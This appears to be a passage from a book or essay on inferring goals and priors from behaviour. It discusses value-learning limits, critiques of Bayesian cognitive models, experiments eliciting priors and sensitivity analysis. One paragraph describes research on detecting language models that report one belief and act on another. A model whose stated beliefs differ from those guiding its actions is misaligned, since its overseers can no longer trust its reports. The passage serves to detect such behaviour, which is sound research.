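Mindermann and Armstrong show that every reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. Even a machine that can predict all of a person's behaviour therefore can't tell from it what her goals are, and more observation wouldn't help. Whatever the machine does to serve her, the result would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some goals that fit her behaviour.

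Mindermann and Armstrong find that choosing the simplest description, measured by the length of the shortest program, doesn't help to identify the right one. Every description of the woman has to determine her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the behaviour itself. "She would act like this whatever she wanted" adds almost nothing to that length, so it is one of the shortest descriptions. Any sensible description also has a reversed version, with opposite goals and a planner that picks the worst option, and this version is longer by little more than two minus signs.

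They also argue, without claiming a proof, that a sensible description must be longer than the silly ones, because it would have to record how strong each of a person's biases is. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would include many such details, and people from different cultures would disagree about some of them.

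Mindermann and Armstrong have to assume a "reasonable" programming language, but they don't settle which languages qualify. They also call a description of a person reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and add that a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

They conclude that the machine needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. No observation of behaviour can supply these. If we assume that the woman wants to stay dry and safe and picks what seems best, we can infer from her broken umbrellas that she gives the curse a probability of more than 1/5. We would infer instead that she enjoys breaking things if we assumed that she knows what her actions lead to. Many programs treat people as usually choosing well and making random errors, which works badly when the errors are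 systematic. For example, a man who is always late because he underestimates journey times would seem to like being late.

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this that we must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that we didn't learn by watching behaviour. Their explanation is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the shared assumptions are correct.

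### Bayesian models of the mind

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they explain perception and judgement as Bayesian inference. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis criticised what they called Bayesian "just-so stories". They argued that a modeller can adjust the prior, the likelihoods and the utilities until the model fits whatever people did, and that simpler theories often predict the results equally well.

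One of Bowers and Davis's examples concerns how fast things seem to move. Faint patterns usually look slower than sharp ones moving at the same speed. The Bayesian explanation is that people expect things to move slowly, and rely more on this expectation when they can't see well. In 2006 Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli estimated such a prior from people's judgements of speed. But other researchers had found that at high speeds, faint patterns can look faster than sharp ones. Bowers and Davis pointed out that Stocker and Simoncelli themselves said their model could fit that result too, with a prior that rises again at high speeds.

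Tom Griffiths, Nick Chater and two colleagues replied that Bayesian modelling is a framework for building theories, and that researchers should test the particular models built with it. They denied that most Bayesians claim people are optimal. In their view, the models help explain why people think as they do by showing what a good solution to the problem people face would look like. Bowers and Davis answered that many Bayesians do seem to make claims about optimality and about what the brain computes.

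Griffiths and his colleagues are right that one bad model doesn't refute a framework, but by the same reasoning the framework's success can't support any particular model. Each fitted prior has to be judged by what else it predicts. Suppose Paul declines the bet on urn A after one red ball and accepts it after two. His prior for urn A must then be between 0.1 and 0.25. This only redescribes what he did, until we use it to predict that he will decline after two reds and a white, and accept after three reds and a white. The prior begins to explain his behaviour if these predictions are correct, but not if the modeller has to give him a new prior for each new sequence of balls.

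A better defence is to measure the prior separately. In 2006 Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict quantities such as a film's total takings, given its takings so far. They used records of real films, lifespans and poems as priors. People's typical answers were close to the Bayesian predictions for most questions. Their answers were too high for the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another group how long a typical pharaoh reigned. That group also overestimated, and a prior based on its answers fitted the first group's predictions much better.

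Measuring the prior is a good answer to the charge that modellers invent priors to fit their data, but it doesn't address the complaint that simpler theories could explain the same results. Michael Mozer and two colleagues showed in 2008 that the group's answers would be much the same if each person remembered only two or three films and made a crude guess from those. The modeller can also still adjust the likelihoods and utilities, unless she measures those too.

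### Asking people what they believe

When testing individuals, researchers can ask each person for a prior. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) describes an experiment at Maastricht University with 99 urns, each holding 100 balls. The first held one red ball, the second two, and so on up to 99. Participants saw one, two or three balls from an urn they couldn't identify, and reported how probable they thought each percentage of red balls was. They then saw three, five or seven more balls from the same urn and reported again. The researchers treated each person's first report as her prior for the second stage, so they could test how she updated even if her first report was strange.

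The participants gave a whole set of probabilities, whereas earlier studies generally asked for a single number, as Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) note in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*. The difference matters because people with different priors can give the same number. Suppose two people both say they expect half the balls in a very large urn to be red. One thinks every proportion equally likely, and the other is nearly certain that it is close to half, as if she had already seen about a hundred balls. After five red balls in a row, the first should expect 86 per cent of the balls to be red and the second only 52 per cent. A researcher who knew only that both had started at half might accuse the first of overreacting or the second of conservatism.

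People may also report one belief and act on another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops a check for this in language models. If an agent acts on the belief she reports, other facts about the situation shouldn't help us predict her choice once we know her report. Suppose the woman with the umbrella says on two mornings that the chance of rain is 30 per cent, but takes her umbrella only on the morning when the barometer is falling. If this happens regularly, 30 per cent probably isn't the belief behind her choice. The paper proves that an aversion to risk or loss can't explain such a pattern by itself, as long as the situation affects how she values her options only through her beliefs. The check would mislead us if the falling air pressure also gave her a headache and made her dread getting wet.

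### Reporting the verdict for a range of priors

A tester who can't be sure of someone's prior can still say which priors would make her behaviour rational. In the experiment with the bingo cages, she might announce beforehand that she will allow any prior for cage A from 1/3, for subjects who rely on the die, to 1/2, for those who ignore it. This table shows the results for four possible subjects:

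| Names cage A after | Priors that make this right | Verdict if the prior must be 1/3 | Verdict if it may be 1/3 to 1/2 | Verdict if it may be anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 reds | 0.26 to 0.42 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4, 5 or 6 reds | 0.42 to 0.59 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 3, 4, 5 or 6 reds | 0.59 to 0.74 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 3 or 4 reds only | None | Fail | Fail | Fail |

She should choose the range before she sees the answers. Otherwise she could extend it to 0.6 so that the subject who names cage A after three reds counts as rational, or shrink it to 1/3 so that the one who waits for four counts as irrational. The researchers in Maastricht took a similar precaution by registering their experiment in advance.

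She should also ask the subjects for their priors before drawing any balls. If the subject who names cage A after three reds had said beforehand that A has a probability of 0.65, then he misunderstood the die but drew the right conclusions from the balls. If he had said 1/3, his mistake lies in how he updates. His answer can't settle the matter if he doesn't act on it, but the tester can at least check whether it fits his choices.

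Statisticians often report how their conclusions change under different priors, which they call a sensitivity analysis. This would suit intelligence scores too. In the example with two levers, "always pull right" scores higher than "always pull left" whenever environment 1 has more than about 54 per cent of the weight. Someone who knows this figure can apply her own weights instead of accepting the tester's.

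The range of priors has to cover different hypotheses as well as different numbers. Suppose the tester assumes that all the deluded student's examiners are fair. If he still thinks he is probably a genius after seven failures, he must have started with odds of more than ten million to one in favour of being a genius, which hardly anyone would defend. But if the tester also allows for jealous examiners, he only needs to have started with odds of slightly more than one to one in favour of "genius with jealous examiners". She should report both figures to show that the student's defence depends on his suspicions about his examiners.
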